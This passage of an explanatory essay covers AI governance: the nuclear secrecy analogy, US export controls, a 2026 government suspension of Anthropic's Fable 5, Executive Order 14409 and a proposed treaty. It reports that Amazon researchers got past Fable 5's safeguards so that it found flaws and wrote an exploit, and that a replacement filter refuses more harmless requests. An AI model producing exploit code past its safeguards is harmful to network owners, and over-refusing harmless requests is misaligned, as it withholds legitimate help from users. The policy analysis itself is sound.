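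The case for the nuclear analogy starts with the scale of the possible harm. If an AI insight could help someone kill millions, it makes little sense for the state's power over it to depend on whether the inventor wanted a patent. Gibbons (2026) mostly criticizes the comparison in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* but accepts that both technologies can concentrate power in one person. An American president can alone order the launch of nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions.

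The harm would come later, when other people misused the model. Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful general-purpose tool to the public.

Besides secrecy, the difficulty of obtaining bomb material limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. By 1967, three of them had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. But most countries lacked the necessary plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes a large industrial plant to make. An AI method that works only in a huge data centre has a similar physical barrier to its use, but a short program for breaking into hospital networks does not.

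In 1946, the US government had paid for most of the knowledge it wanted to control. Companies and universities in many countries now produce AI research and have published most of its foundations. A born-secret rule might be defensible for a few narrow subjects, such as working designs for self-spreading cyberweapons. If it covered AI insights in general, it would restrict far more harmless work than dangerous work, and foreign laboratories could ignore it.

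### Export controls and published research

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main American export rules for items with both civilian and military uses. The rules cover technology, including information needed to develop or produce a controlled item. An engineer who explains a controlled method to a foreign colleague in California makes a "deemed export" to that colleague's country.

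The rules exempt published information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Research qualifies only if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted secrecy for commercial or security reasons. An academic can therefore send a paper about a dangerous AI method to a foreign conference without a licence.

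This exemption makes it legally simpler to post dangerous code for everyone than to share it only with vetted defenders abroad. If the academic publishes the paper but withholds the code as too dangerous, they no longer intend to publish the code, so the rules apply to it. This usually has no consequence, because few entries on the control list cover AI methods, but anyone who wants to share the code abroad must first check whether it is controlled.

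The export rules also treat sharing a model's weights differently from giving someone access to the model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving a foreigner the weights is probably a release of technology, but the Trump administration eliminated the control-list category that would have covered weights when it rescinded a Biden-era rule in May 2025. Someone who only sends prompts to a model sees neither its weights nor its code.

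### How the government took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of a chatbot. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had also given Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in the defensive programme it began with Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
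| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national to use them, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
| 23 June | A legal technology company sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

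The controls lasted 18 days and the public went without Fable 5 until the 19th, so accounts of the suspension give both figures.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

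Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

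Administration officials gave a different account, saying that Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot determine who was right about the danger.

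Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

The letter's legal basis was weak. It was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter covered nearly every foreigner. BIS had also written in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. According to the Harvard essay, the government will probably argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its replies (distillation). But giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the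 United States is not a deemed export under the rules, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether rival models had the same abilities and whether he had followed the process the law requires for controlling an emerging technology. Kessler testified that no other agencies had conducted a review and that this kind of letter did not require one.

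The dangerous finding in this episode was Amazon's technique, but the government, oddly, restricted the model. The letter did not stop anyone from publishing the technique. Export law might have applied more naturally to the technique, at least if Amazon had shared it with a foreigner in confidence, since that would be a real transfer of information. Once somebody published the technique, export law would no longer have applied to it.

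### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the letter. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary review in three steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency design classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
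2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and helps to choose those partners.

Trump's AI executive order seeks 30-day government access to frontier models, while an earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order states that its review section does not authorise the government to require a licence to develop, publish or release models.

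The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the government's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. Hickok, who opposes much of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Semafor adds that early knowledge of a model's offensive abilities could be strategically valuable, and that a government would want to keep it private anyway.

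But the White House kept the whole framework secret, including the rules for companies. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A coalition from the left and right called on the White House to publish it, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

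De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review is needed but argues that a developer should be able to predict whether its model will face one. Export controls on encryption once allowed this because officials published the key lengths that triggered them, while keeping their assessment methods classified. She also wants the developer to have a right of appeal and to be free to release the model once the review's time limit passes, unless the government invokes a specific law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the work.

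Critics also doubt that the review is voluntary, and Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Given the example of the Fable 5 letter, a company might reasonably treat the review as compulsory. If the review is voluntary, however, a reckless company can skip it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

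Six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

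Order 14409 affects AI insights only indirectly. A researcher can still publish a better method for attacking computers without showing it to any official. But the Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face probing questions about model design and training data, so officials may learn of some dangerous methods in confidence. The order also creates a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. This would help with the slowest part of Anthropic's disclosure programme, although the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next budget.

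### A treaty against some AI research

None of the American powers can stop a laboratory in another country from publishing the same finding. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team proposed a remedy in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses human abilities until it was safe to do so. Members would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ computing operations and track the chips that could carry them out.

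The draft restricts research as well because a limit on computing weakens as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after $t$ years a run at the limit achieves as much as today's methods would with

$$10^{24} \times 3^t$$

operations. After four years the limit would allow models that now take 81 times as much computing.

The restricted research includes better methods for creating frontier models, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and more powerful chips. It also includes ways to train models on scattered or consumer hardware, because inspectors would struggle to detect such training. An international technical body would decide which research governments monitor and which they ban. A ban goes further than a secrecy order, which lets an inventor keep working in private.

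Because inspectors cannot count ideas as they can count chips, the draft relies on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites to detect forbidden research.

The history of biological weapons gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them, which had no inspectors, and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. His case supports the draft's reliance on insiders, but he came forward 17 years after the convention opened for signature. Supporters can reply that researchers usually need large experiments to prove a frontier method, and that their chip use would reveal these experiments, but this argument is weaker for methods designed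 to need fewer chips.

Deciding what to ban would also be difficult. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful to a criminal. In the United States, a treaty could not override the First Amendment, so a ban on publishing papers would face the same constitutional challenge as a secrecy order. The technical body would also collect knowledge of the most dangerous methods in one place, making it an obvious target for spies.

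The draft concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Trump maintains that AI development cannot be slowed, according to iDNES.cz. Even an agreement that stopped eight of the ten laboratories in the earlier example from publishing would leave a 19% chance that at least one of the other two wrongly published.
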